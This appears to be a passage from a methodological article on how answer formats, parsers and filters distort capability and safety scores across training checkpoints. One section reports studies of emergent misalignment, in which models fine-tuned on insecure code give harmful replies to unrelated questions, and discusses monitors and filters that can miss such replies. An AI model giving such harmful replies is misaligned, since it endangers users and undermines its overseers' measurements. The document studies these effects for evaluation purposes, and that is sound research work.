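Elsewhere in the paper, the free-continuation figure for Qwen3-32B on MATH-500 is 70% or 82%, but the gap is large in every version.

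Many of the forced answers look like unfinished work. One problem is to find the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to 99 − 100, which is −50. Qwen3-32B gave 50 when forced, but −50 in all eight free continuations. Another problem is to apply the function 2ˣ four times, starting from 1, and take the square root of the result. The correct answer is 256, but the forced answer was 4, the value after two of the four steps.

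The wording of the stem also affects the score, and a single badly chosen stem could make a capable model look nearly incapable. On 100 MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-32B scored between 5% and 41% across five stems when forced to answer, compared with 80% when it continued freely.

Wang and Zhu claim in their subtitle that models "know the answer before they can say it", but free continuation doesn't show this, because the model may work out the answer after the cut. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, the continuations averaged 2,276 tokens, which is easily long enough to solve the problem. When they gave the model no earlier working and took the majority answer from eight fresh attempts, it scored 87.6% on the problems it could solve, compared with 89.0% for continuations from the 10% point. The first tenth of the working therefore contributed very little on this benchmark. The experiment is good evidence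 that a forced answer understates what a model can do with time to reason, but it only weakly supports the claim that the model already had the answer at the cut.

The gap shrank from 54 points after 10% of the working to about 5 after 70%. An evaluator can therefore let the model finish its reasoning before adding the stem. This is harder with an early checkpoint that rambles or repeats itself, because the evaluator has to decide where to cut it off and may do so before it has reached an answer.

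### What a pass and a failure show

An early pass on a constrained-answer check is evidence of earlier ability only if guessing can't explain the score. On 100 four-option questions, a model that guesses at random scores 33% or higher less than one time in twenty. Moving the correct answer through every position guards against a bias toward one letter. But the options can also reveal the answer. Lee, Jung and colleagues cite studies in which models scored surprisingly well with part or all of the question removed, so an evaluator should also score the options without the question.

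Open-ended answers also need careful interpretation. In Wang and Zhu's experiment, 9% to 16% of forced answers were marked correct on problems the models had otherwise failed to solve.

Guessing also complicates comparisons between checkpoints. If a model guesses evenly among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, then

share of answers known = (score − 25%) / 75%.

Suppose that a free-text score jumps from 3% to 55%, while the score from comparing letters rises from 40% to 55% between the same two checkpoints. After correcting for guessing, the share of answers that the model knows has doubled, from 20% to 40%. So even if 37 of the 52 points could be attributed to format, the other 15 are not a small improvement. The 40% score at the earlier checkpoint shows that the model had some of the ability before the jump, but not that the ability stayed the same.

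Passing a check also shows only that the model can do what the check required. A model that needs a stem to produce an answer may not produce one for a user who doesn't supply the stem.

A failure is much weaker evidence, because the model may be able to give the right answer in words but not by letter, may be about to write something else, or may need several lines of working. It counts for more if the options hold most of the probability and the same checkpoint answers easy questions correctly in the same form. Repeated failure under those conditions is a good reason to doubt that the model has learned a fact that takes one step to recall, but failing to answer in one token is almost no evidence about whether it could solve a ten-step problem.

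## Behaviours counted by a parser: self-correction, code warnings and misaligned replies

Evaluators also use programs to count behaviours, such as how often a model corrects its own mistakes, warns about unsafe code or gives harmful replies. Most behaviours have no answer key, so the program looks for a sign of the behaviour, such as a verdict line or a low rating from a judge. If the program can't read an output, the evaluator often records the behaviour as absent.

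A parser that misses a case of harmful behaviour makes the model look safer, so the error is less likely to make anyone suspicious than a missed exam answer, which makes the model look worse.

### Why the denominator matters

Let q again be the extraction rate, and p the share of readable outputs that show the behaviour. If unread outputs count as "behaviour absent", then

measured rate = q × p,

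which has the same form as the formula for accuracy. If the evaluator drops unread outputs, the measured rate is p. Its denominator is then the number of readable outputs, which can change from one checkpoint to the next.

In this invented example, a model writes 1,000 replies at each checkpoint. The program finds 40 harmful replies every time, and only the number of replies it fails to read changes.

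| Unread replies | Harmful rate, unread counted as harmless | Harmful rate, unread dropped | Lowest and highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 200 | 4% | 5% | 4% to 24% |
| 500 | 4% | 8% | 4% to 54% |

Excluding replies that the parser can't read doubles the measured rate of harmful replies, although the parser finds no more of them than before. Counting the unreadable replies as harmless keeps the rate flat, but would hide a real increase if the model had started writing harmful replies in a format the parser can't read.

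### Self-correction that only makes an answer readable

To measure self-correction, evaluators usually have a model answer a question, review its work and answer again. A change from wrong to right counts as a correction. But a first answer that the parser can't read also scores as wrong, so the model can seem to correct a mistake when it has only restated the same answer in a readable format.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated these cases. They tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, and Gemma-4-12B. They asked each model to review its reasoning, fix any errors and otherwise keep its answer, for up to two rounds, without telling it whether the answer was right. They then split the change in accuracy exactly:

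total change = content + recovery + loss.

Content is the share of questions that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong, among questions where the extractor could read both answers. Recovery is the share where only the final answer was readable and it was right. Loss is the share where the first answer was right and the final one was unreadable, counted as a negative. A question where neither answer was readable scores zero both times and adds nothing.

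The study has 29 combinations of model, task and prompt. The table shows six of them, in percentage points.

| Model and benchmark | Total change | Content | Recovery | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.8B, ARC-Challenge | −4.0 | −4.7 | +1.3 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.7 | −0.3 |
| Qwen 4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0.0 | +10.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 12B, MMLU | +4.0 | 0.0 | +4.0 | 0.0 |
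| Qwen 4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

Reviewing its work lowered the 2B model's accuracy on MMLU questions where both its first and revised answers were readable, even though its overall score appeared to rise by 8 points. In the 12 combinations where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, the format effect was larger than the content effect by a median of 5.5 points. TriviaQA is an exception, since the 4B model did improve some of its short factual answers.

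The content part varied with model size. On GSM8K, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the 0.8B and 2B Qwen models changed between 4.5% and 19.9% of their readable answers, and the changes did more harm than good in five of six cases. The 4B and 9B models changed at most 3.1%, and their content effect was within one point of zero. Gemma changed none of its readable answers on three benchmarks. The contrast between the smaller and larger Qwen models is clear, but it comes from only four models. When Chen and colleagues treated each model as one observation, the p-value was 1/3, the lowest possible with four models.

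#### How prompts reversed the effect

An earlier set of prompts showed the answer line with a placeholder, which the models sometimes copied literally. The review request also led to long derivations that hit the token limit. Reviewing lowered the 2B model's MMLU score by 5.3 points with these prompts, but raised it by 8.0 with clearer prompts and a higher token limit. The format effect went from −5.7 to +10.3, enough to explain the whole reversal.

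The paper claims that the format effect closely follows the total in every such comparison, but its own figures for the smallest models contradict this. With the earlier prompts, the 2B model lost 21.3 points on GSM8K, 9.0 of them from content.

The answer marker also caused extraction errors. Chen and colleagues copied another group's self-correction prompts, which ask for the answer between pairs of hash marks, but Qwen models also use pairs of hash marks for headings. The 9B model's GSM8K score fell from 89.5% to 88.2% over the full procedure, although the content part of the change was slightly positive.

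#### Whether recovered answers were already there

The model sometimes reaches a recovered answer only during the review. It may have run out of tokens before finishing its working the first time. To test this, Chen and colleagues added a short answer stem to each stored text and allowed only an option letter or a number to follow, which made every answer readable.

The 9B model's gain on MMLU fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, and the 4B model's from 10.5 to 4.8. The 0.8B model's gain of 2.0 points became a loss of 1.7. In the six cases where at least 8% of first answers were unreadable, the median result moved 71% of the way from the total change to the part due to content. The abstract gives this figure for all 14 cases tested, but it applies only to those six.

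More than a third of the 9B model's gain and almost half of the 4B model's remained. When a model is forced to choose a letter before finishing its first attempt, that letter may be little more than a guess, while the reviewed text may contain a finished solution. If so, the remaining gain comes from having more room to finish the solution, which is useful but isn't the same as finding a mistake.

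Chen and colleagues also tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Reviewing raised their scores by 8.0 to 27.5 points, and none of the gain was attributed to content in any of the five tests. Chen and colleagues infer that format matters even more at large scale. This inference is weak because 22% to 49% of the first answers were unreadable, which exceeded the study's own 25% limit in four of the five tests. The token limit may have been too low for wordier models.

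### Warnings about unsafe code

Changing the extractor should matter less when the model only has to give a one-word verdict. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested this with pairs of C and C++ functions. Each pair contained a function with a security flaw and the same function after a fix. A model got the pair right only if it flagged the flawed version and cleared the fixed one.

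The prompt asked for a first line reading "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable". One extractor searched for this line. Alternatively, three language models served as judges, each reading the full analysis and reporting its conclusion. Across 68 models, using a judge changed the share of correct pairs by a median of only 0.1 points. Most models wrote the line as requested, and the judges' conclusions nearly always matched it.

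The changes for individual models ranged from −11 to +17 points, and the largest occurred where the verdict line was missing, oddly written or inconsistent with the rest of the text.

| Model | Problem | Correct pairs, original extractor | Correct pairs, judge or more tolerant extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | Verdict in bold type, missed for 14% of functions | 8.3% | 11.4% |
| VulnLLM-R-7B | Wrote "Correct Answer: vulnerable", its training format, for 27% of functions | 7% | 12% |
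| A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | No verdict line in 19% of replies | 10% | 16% to 20% |
| A gpt-oss-20b variant with refusals removed | Analysis often contradicted the verdict line | 0.6% | 16% to 18% |

Cichoń and Dmitruk compared finished models, but the same errors could make a score jump during training. If VulnLLM-R learned to write the requested line, its score might rise by about five points even if it judged code no better. The gpt-oss variant wrote "vulnerable" for both functions in 99% of pairs, but the judges often took its analysis to mean the opposite, so it isn't clear which verdict to count.

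The judges also made errors. One judge, gpt-oss-120b, tended to read "not vulnerable" as "vulnerable", which lowered GPT-5.2's score from 11.1% to 6.4%. Another, Grok 4.3, returned "not vulnerable" for all 86 empty outputs it judged, so a model that stopped producing text would appear to no longer find flaws.

A low token limit also removed verdicts. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, 19.3% of GPT-5.2's outputs had no verdict line, compared with none at 32,768. On 90 pairs, the share of correct pairs was 2.2 points higher at the higher limit, but the 95% interval runs from −2.2 to +6.7, so the effect on the score is uncertain.

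The metric mattered much more than the extractor. Many papers report F1, which combines the share of flaws a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A model that flags every function gets an F1 of 0.67 on balanced data. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 on five of six benchmarks, yet it got only 8% to 12% of the pairs right on those five because it usually flagged both versions in a pair. A rise in warnings during training may therefore mean that a model flags more code without getting better at finding flaws, and a perfect extractor would show the same rise.

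### Harmful replies after narrow fine-tuning

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give harmful replies to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Later studies have tracked the effect through training to find when it begins.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual scoring procedure. GPT-4o rates how well each reply agrees with human values, from 0 to 100. It can also label a reply CODE, if it is Python code unrelated to the question, or REFUSAL. In a separate call, it rates the reply's coherence from 0 to 100. The evaluator drops replies labelled CODE or REFUSAL and those with a coherence score of 50 or less, then counts each remaining reply as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30.

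The coherence filter is useful because gibberish might otherwise get a low alignment score and count as harmful, as *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains. A model trained on code may also answer an ordinary question with a program, which fails to answer the question but isn't necessarily harmful.

But studies differ in what they filter out. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) drops code and incoherent replies but counts refusals as fully aligned. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts a reply as emergent misalignment only if it also falls outside the subject of the fine-tuning. Suppose 100 replies include 8 misaligned ones, 20 refusals and 20 that are code or incoherent. With the code and incoherent replies removed, dropping refusals too gives a rate of 8 in 60, or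 13%, while counting them as aligned gives 8 in 80, or 10%. If the model later gives harmless replies instead of refusing, the first rate falls to 10% and the second stays the same.

#### Whether filtering could move the onset

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters every 10 training steps. At each checkpoint, the model answered each of 72 questions once, and they called the checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the scoreable replies were misaligned. They chose learning rates to exclude roughly 20% of replies at the end of training.

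When all 72 replies can be scored, four misaligned ones give a rate of 5.6%, just below the threshold for classing the checkpoint as dangerous. If the filter removes 14 of the other replies, the same four give a rate of 6.9%, and the checkpoint is classed as dangerous even though it gave no more misaligned replies.

Dropping a fifth of the replies can multiply a rate by at most 1.25, so this effect is small. In one setting, the Llama model's rate rose from near zero to 29.2%, far more than dropped replies could explain by shrinking the denominator. The filter could cause a larger error if it removed harmful replies at early checkpoints, for instance because the model wrote them as code, and kept such replies later, once the model had returned to prose.

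Nghiem and colleagues also built a monitor that uses the model's internal state before the model writes a reply. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, the monitor raised an alarm at or before the checkpoint where the measured misalignment rate crossed 6%. This suggests that more than the form of the replies had changed. But they had fitted the monitor to filtered misalignment rates from other runs, so it isn't an independent check on when misalignment began.

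*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) used a measure that should depend less on format. Models completed 240 unfinished sentences three times each, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein then compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. If training on code merely made replies clumsier or more like programs, both copies should show it, so the comparison should remove much of that effect.

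Only 2 of the 12 open models consistently became misaligned. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint at which the copies did not differ significantly. This is fairly good evidence that most of the misalignment came late. But a small early difference might not reach significance, so misalignment could have begun earlier than measured.

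Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful replies. Under the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its replies were misaligned. When the prompt asked it to write its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. For GPT-4.1, it rose from at most 2.1% to 43.3%. The new prompt changed the model's behaviour, so a parsing failure doesn't explain these increases. But an evaluator who discarded everything that looked like Python could have missed most of the harmful replies, so the researchers told their code judge not to treat the requested string as code.

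Surface features of the training data can also affect the result. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models at first seemed to recover after only a few well-behaved examples. When the researchers evened out these features while keeping the data's meaning, the models could again cycle repeatedly between misalignment and recovery. The researchers found no internal change that reliably predicted the onset.

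No published study appears to have shown that an onset of emergent misalignment was a parsing artefact. A direct test would score the excluded replies at every checkpoint, but none seems to have been published. Filtering is unlikely to explain misalignment rates of 25% or more, but it could easily change the checkpoint at which a run crosses a 6% threshold, because with 72 replies a single reply can determine whether the run crosses it.

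## How to test an apparent onset

An evaluator who sees a score jump should start with the easiest checks. Plotting the extraction rate and re-reading stored outputs take minutes. Labelling outputs by hand takes hours, and trying other prompts requires the saved checkpoints. The most demanding control is to train every checkpoint a little further before testing it.

In a hypothetical run, a model is trained for 400 steps of reinforcement learning. At each of five checkpoints, it answers the same 1,000 four-option questions, and a strict extractor accepts only a letter in a box. The model is equally likely to box right and wrong answers, so strict accuracy is the extraction rate times the share of its final answers, boxed or not, that are right.

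| Step | Extraction rate | Committed answers that are right | Strict accuracy | Right answers the extractor misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 52% | 4.2% | 47.8% |
| 50 | 35% | 53% | 18.6% | 34.4% |
| 100 | 90% | 55% | 49.5% | 5.5% |
| 200 | 97% | 60% | 58.2% | 1.8% |
| 400 | 98% | 66% | 64.7% | 1.3% |

The strict score rises by 45.3 points in the first 100 steps, but the committed answers improve by only 3 points, so the other 42.3 are format gain. Over the next 300 steps the score rises by 15.2 points, of which 4.2 are format gain and 11 come from better answers. The answers therefore improve almost four times as much after the steep part of the curve as during it.

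The evaluator doesn't know the share of committed answers that are right and has to estimate it.

### Checks on stored outputs

When plotted together, the extraction rate climbs from 8% to 90% between steps 0 and 100, while the score climbs from 4.2% to 49.5%. That is good reason to suspect a parsing failure, but the plot doesn't show whether the answers the extractor missed were right. If the extractor never credits a wrong answer, the true share of right answers at step 0 lies anywhere between 4.2% and 96.2%, so the rise in score could come entirely from learning the format or entirely from a real gain in ability.

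The same arithmetic is more useful later in the run. Between 49.5% and 59.5% of the answers are right at step 100, and between 64.7% and 66.7% at step 400. So the model improved by at least 5.2 points, even if every unread answer was right at step 100 and wrong at step 400.

Next, the evaluator runs one fixed extractor over the outputs from all five checkpoints, which needs only an ordinary processor. Outputs it can't parse count as wrong. Lyu pools a comparison only if the extractor finds an answer in at least half of each model's outputs and the two extraction rates are within 20 percentage points of each other. In the comparisons behind the 82% format share, it found answers in 87% of the base models' outputs and 88% of the trained models'. The extractor can still make different errors on two models with similar rates, so it is worth labelling some outputs by hand.

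To get a confidence interval, the evaluator can resample the questions, as Lyu does, and recompute the gain for each new sample. Each question's outputs from the two checkpoints should stay together, because a question that is hard at step 0 is usually hard at step 100 too.

Annotators can then read outputs that the strict extractor couldn't parse. The run has 920 of these at step 0 and 100 at step 100. The annotators read a random 100 from step 0 and all 100 from step 100, in mixed order and without seeing the answer key or the step number. For each output, they record the final answer or note that there isn't one.

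Suppose that 52 of the 100 outputs from step 0 turn out to be right, and 55 of the 100 from step 100. The margin of error for the sample from step 0, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 100) = 9.8 points.

Unparsed outputs make up 92% of the total at step 0, so their 9.8-point margin of error becomes 0.92 × 9.8, or 9.0 points, across all answers. The real gain up to step 100 is therefore 3 points, plus or minus 9, so it could be anywhere from a loss of 6 to a gain of 12.

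This estimate is too imprecise to show whether the model learned anything in those 100 steps, but it does show that most of the jump is format gain. Even if the real gain was 12 points, format gain accounts for at least 33 of the 45 points. Reading 400 outputs from step 0 would halve the margin of error. The annotators should also check a sample of the outputs that the extractor parsed.

### Checks that need new outputs

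The evaluator can next put the same solved examples before every question and generate new answers from the checkpoints at steps 0 and 100. If the extraction rate at step 0 rises to 85% and the strict score to 44%, the examples have produced about 40 of the 45 points without any training. Examples from a different subject are best because they show the answer format but give little help with the questions.

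If the examples don't help, the evaluator has learned much less. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) put four examples in the prompts of 18 models on four standard benchmarks. The median gain was only 3.3 points, and in one run Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy at sorting news stories fell by 26.7 points.

The effect of examples can also change during training. Gröger and colleagues tried to get OLMo-2-7B to produce 100 behaviours, such as answering in Thai script or only in questions. With two examples in the prompt, the model produced 91 of them after supervised fine-tuning but 82 after the next stage, which trained it on human or machine preferences between answers. A later checkpoint may therefore do worse with examples only because it copies them less readily.

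A constrained-answer check takes less computing than generating whole answers, but its result is harder to interpret because the model must answer without working through the question first. Suppose the evaluator adds "The correct option is" to each prompt, and the model ranks the right letter highest on 50% of questions at step 0 and 53% at step 100. Corrected for guessing, these scores are about 33% and 37%, so most of the ability this check can detect was present before the jump. A score near 25% at step 0 would not refute the annotators' finding that the text contained right answers.

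The second format should miss little of what a model knows. Elhelo and colleagues found that 72.3% of the facts OLMo-3-7B had learned in some other format carried over to multiple choice by the expected checkpoint, but only 31.9% carried over to sentence completion. This favours multiple choice, provided the model has learned to use the options.

It also helps to test several checkpoints on each side of the jump, because a single bad one could easily make an ability seem absent. Elhelo and colleagues had to leave out 113 combinations of fact and format because the model had learned the format earlier but no longer met their threshold for it at the checkpoint they needed.

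### Giving every model the same practice

None of these checks changes the weights, so a model that knows the material may still fail them because it handles the test badly. A stronger control is to train every model on the task in the same way and then compare their scores.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters before and after fine-tuning. With the same pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 initially scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Fine-tuning every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K, shrank the gap to half a point on both benchmarks.

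The newer models' advantage on multiple choice came largely from the format. On ARC-Challenge, they led by 0.1 points with cloze scoring and by 12.0 points with lettered options. After every model was trained on the MMLU training questions, which come from other benchmarks, the gap with lettered options was 1.4 points.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also checked whether further training could remove an advantage they had created. They trained copies of older models on the task, and the copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After they trained both groups further on the task, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

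#### What happened to the apparent emergence

To locate the onset, they modelled accuracy A as

A = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN.

Here r is the score for guessing, C is the pretraining compute, and c is the logarithm of the compute at which scores begin to rise. The slope after that point is α. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the gap between the two groups. For the emergence test, the paper used only the older models and refitted α and c as these models were trained on the task. It also fitted a straight line to accuracy against log C, with no threshold, and measured how much of the variation the line explained.

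| Practice examples | Computation at which MMLU scores begin to rise, in operations | Variation explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

Without practice examples, scores begin to rise at about the scale of Pythia-6.9B. After training on 64,000 examples, scores begin to rise at about the scale of Pythia-410M, with less than a twentieth of the computation, and a straight line fits them nearly as well as any curve could. Most of the apparent threshold therefore depended on how little the smaller models had been trained on such examples. Switching the metric to the Brier score had not removed the threshold.

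It is less certain that practice only corrected a format problem. Learning where to put a letter probably takes far fewer than 16,000 examples, yet the threshold halved again between 16,000 and 64,000. Small models may be slow to connect options with letters, or they may have been learning to compare the options or picking up some facts. The GSM8K result is weaker evidence about format because 600,000 mathematics examples could easily teach some mathematics.

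#### Practice without an answer key

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, use much less outside information. They first apply reinforcement learning to a single example with a known answer, so the model learns the form of the task. They then continue training on the benchmark's own questions, without the answer key. The model writes 32 answers to each question, and training rewards the most common one, whether or not it is right.

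In published scores, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B average 27 points above the base model. After Wang and Heckel gave all the models this practice, the gap almost disappeared. A version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept its lead, so the control doesn't erase every difference.

Wang and Heckel saw a similar pattern with a Llama-based model of 3 billion parameters. After practice, the base model's score on MATH-500 rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while its fine-tuned successor's fell from 50.0% to 46.3%, narrowing the gap from 49.4 points to 5.8. Some of the narrowing may be due to a difference in evaluation, because the earlier scores came from other researchers' papers and the later ones from Wang and Heckel's own evaluation. Running their evaluation on the models before practice would separate the two effects.

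Training on the test questions, even without the answers, could raise a model's score by adapting it to those particular questions. To check for this, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same, so the models hadn't just adapted to particular questions. Using a different single example changed the MATH-500 score by less than a point. When they instead fine-tuned a 1.5B model on 1,000 worked examples, its score varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset the examples came from.

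The single example can be essential. On a test of diagnosing patients from their records, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with majority voting alone ended up answering "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses. Those answers agreed with the majority, so training kept rewarding them. Majority voting is also poorly suited to programming tasks, because two correct programs rarely have the same text.

The method takes longer than a plain test but less time than ordinary fine-tuning. For one small model on GSM8K, testing alone took 19 minutes, practice and testing took about two hours, and fine-tuning followed by testing took more than ten hours.

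Majority voting can make a right answer dependable only if the model already gives it some of the time. If 40% of a model's attempts agree on the right answer and the rest are scattered, training can push that 40% towards 100%. Equal scores after practice therefore show that the base model could reach the same level with a little training, not that it was equally reliable beforehand.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, consider it useful to test a model both as it stands, to see whether it is ready for use, and after practice, to see what it could achieve once someone adapts it. The difference also matters for rankings. In a post about this work, Zhang (2026) reports an average Kendall's tau of 0.52 between the rankings that 24 benchmarks gave 61 models without practice. This means that two benchmarks put a pair of models in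 the same order only about 76% of the time.

### Whether practice teaches the ability

The main objection to this control is that practice may teach the ability it is meant to reveal. In one clear case, Gröger and colleagues trained early checkpoints to answer in various non-Latin scripts. They used a separate LoRA for each script, trained on answers to 160 questions. A LoRA is a small set of added weights that leaves the original weights unchanged.

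After a billion tokens of pretraining, OLMo-2-1B produced 38 or 39 of 42 scripts with a LoRA and none with two examples in the prompt. The earliest Pythia-12B checkpoint tested produced 39 or 40 of 40 with a LoRA and none with examples. An evaluator who relied on LoRA training would date these behaviours to the beginning of pretraining.

To find out whether the LoRA had added something new, Gröger and colleagues also trained a weaker adapter that adds one fixed vector at each layer. These vectors are the same for every question, so any difference between the answers to two questions has to come from the original model.

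| OLMo-2-7B after | Scripts with a LoRA | Scripts with fixed vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion tokens | 40 to 42 of 42 | 7 or 8 |
| 105 billion tokens | 42 of 42 | 38 to 41 |

They conclude that the early LoRA added an ability the model lacked, and that by 105 billion tokens the model already had the ability and the LoRA could activate it. This is a reasonable reading, but the behaviour is fairly easy, since an answer counted if it was in the right script and wasn't too short or repetitive, even if it made no sense.

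Practice helped much less on tests of knowledge. Gröger and colleagues also trained LoRAs on the full training sets of 17 benchmarks. At 9 billion tokens, only three of these LoRAs beat the score for always giving the most common answer, and all three were for classifying texts. The LoRAs for science questions and professional subjects didn't help. At 449 billion tokens, 16 of the 17 LoRAs beat the score for always giving the most common answer.

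By then, practice was also revealing abilities that did not show up in the ordinary score. At 449 billion tokens, OLMo-2-7B scored 28% on HellaSwag, where guessing among the four endings would score 25%. It scored 75% with a LoRA and 71% with the fixed vectors. Because the fixed vectors are the weaker adapter and did almost as well, most of this gain probably came from what the model had already learned.

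#### Limiting what practice can teach

One precaution is to use very little training data and test on different content, because a few examples can switch on a general skill but can't supply facts they don't contain. Gröger and colleagues trained the fixed vectors on just 8 examples of simple transformations, such as repeating the last word of a text. On texts not used in training, these vectors achieved 68% of the gain from 80 examples. With an invented table that matched letters with words, 8 examples led the model to give the right word for 28% of prompts with a letter from those examples, but for only 0.1% of prompts with any other letter.

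The size of the adapter matters as well. In another experiment, models had to count the vowels in a list of made-up words and give the remainder after division by three, so guessing would score 33%. The researchers found no sign of the answer in the original models' internal states. After 10,000 training examples, Llama-3.2-3B scored 37% with fixed vectors, 43% with a small LoRA and 55% with a larger one. If the score after practice keeps rising with more data or a larger adapter, the practice is probably teaching the model something.

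Another precaution is to train the model on the answer format using unrelated content. For the invented run, the evaluator could train the checkpoint from step 0 on questions such as "The door is green. What colour is the door?", with four lettered options and the answer in a box. If its score on the real questions then rises to about 50%, the gain can't come from learning the subject, because the training didn't cover it.

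A failure would again be weaker evidence, because the habit may not transfer. When Gröger and colleagues tested adapters across their 17 benchmarks, the fixed vectors raised accuracy by an average of 12.4 points on the benchmark they were trained for. On the other 16, accuracy fell by 0.4 points, the same as with random vectors. Many of those benchmarks need different kinds of answers, so practice with lettered options may transfer better to other lettered questions.

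In a scrambled-label control, the evaluator trains two copies of the checkpoint on the same questions from the subject being tested. One copy gets the right answers, and the other gets those answers shuffled among the questions. Both can learn the format, but only the first can learn which answers are right. The evaluator then scores both on new questions using the correct key.

Gröger and colleagues made more limited use of random labels, both training and testing adapters on them. Accuracy stayed between 33% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. This shows that their test didn't leak answers, since nothing else could predict a random label. It doesn't show how much of a gain comes from format, because that requires testing the scrambled copy against the real answers.

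Suppose the checkpoint from step 0 scores 56% after practice with the right answers and 50% after practice with shuffled ones. Its original score was 4.2%, so about 46 of the 52 points gained didn't depend on correct answers. The other 6 could come from learning the subject, or from a lower score in the control because shuffled answers teach a model to ignore the question. The evaluator can reduce that effect by stopping practice as soon as the extraction rate levels off.
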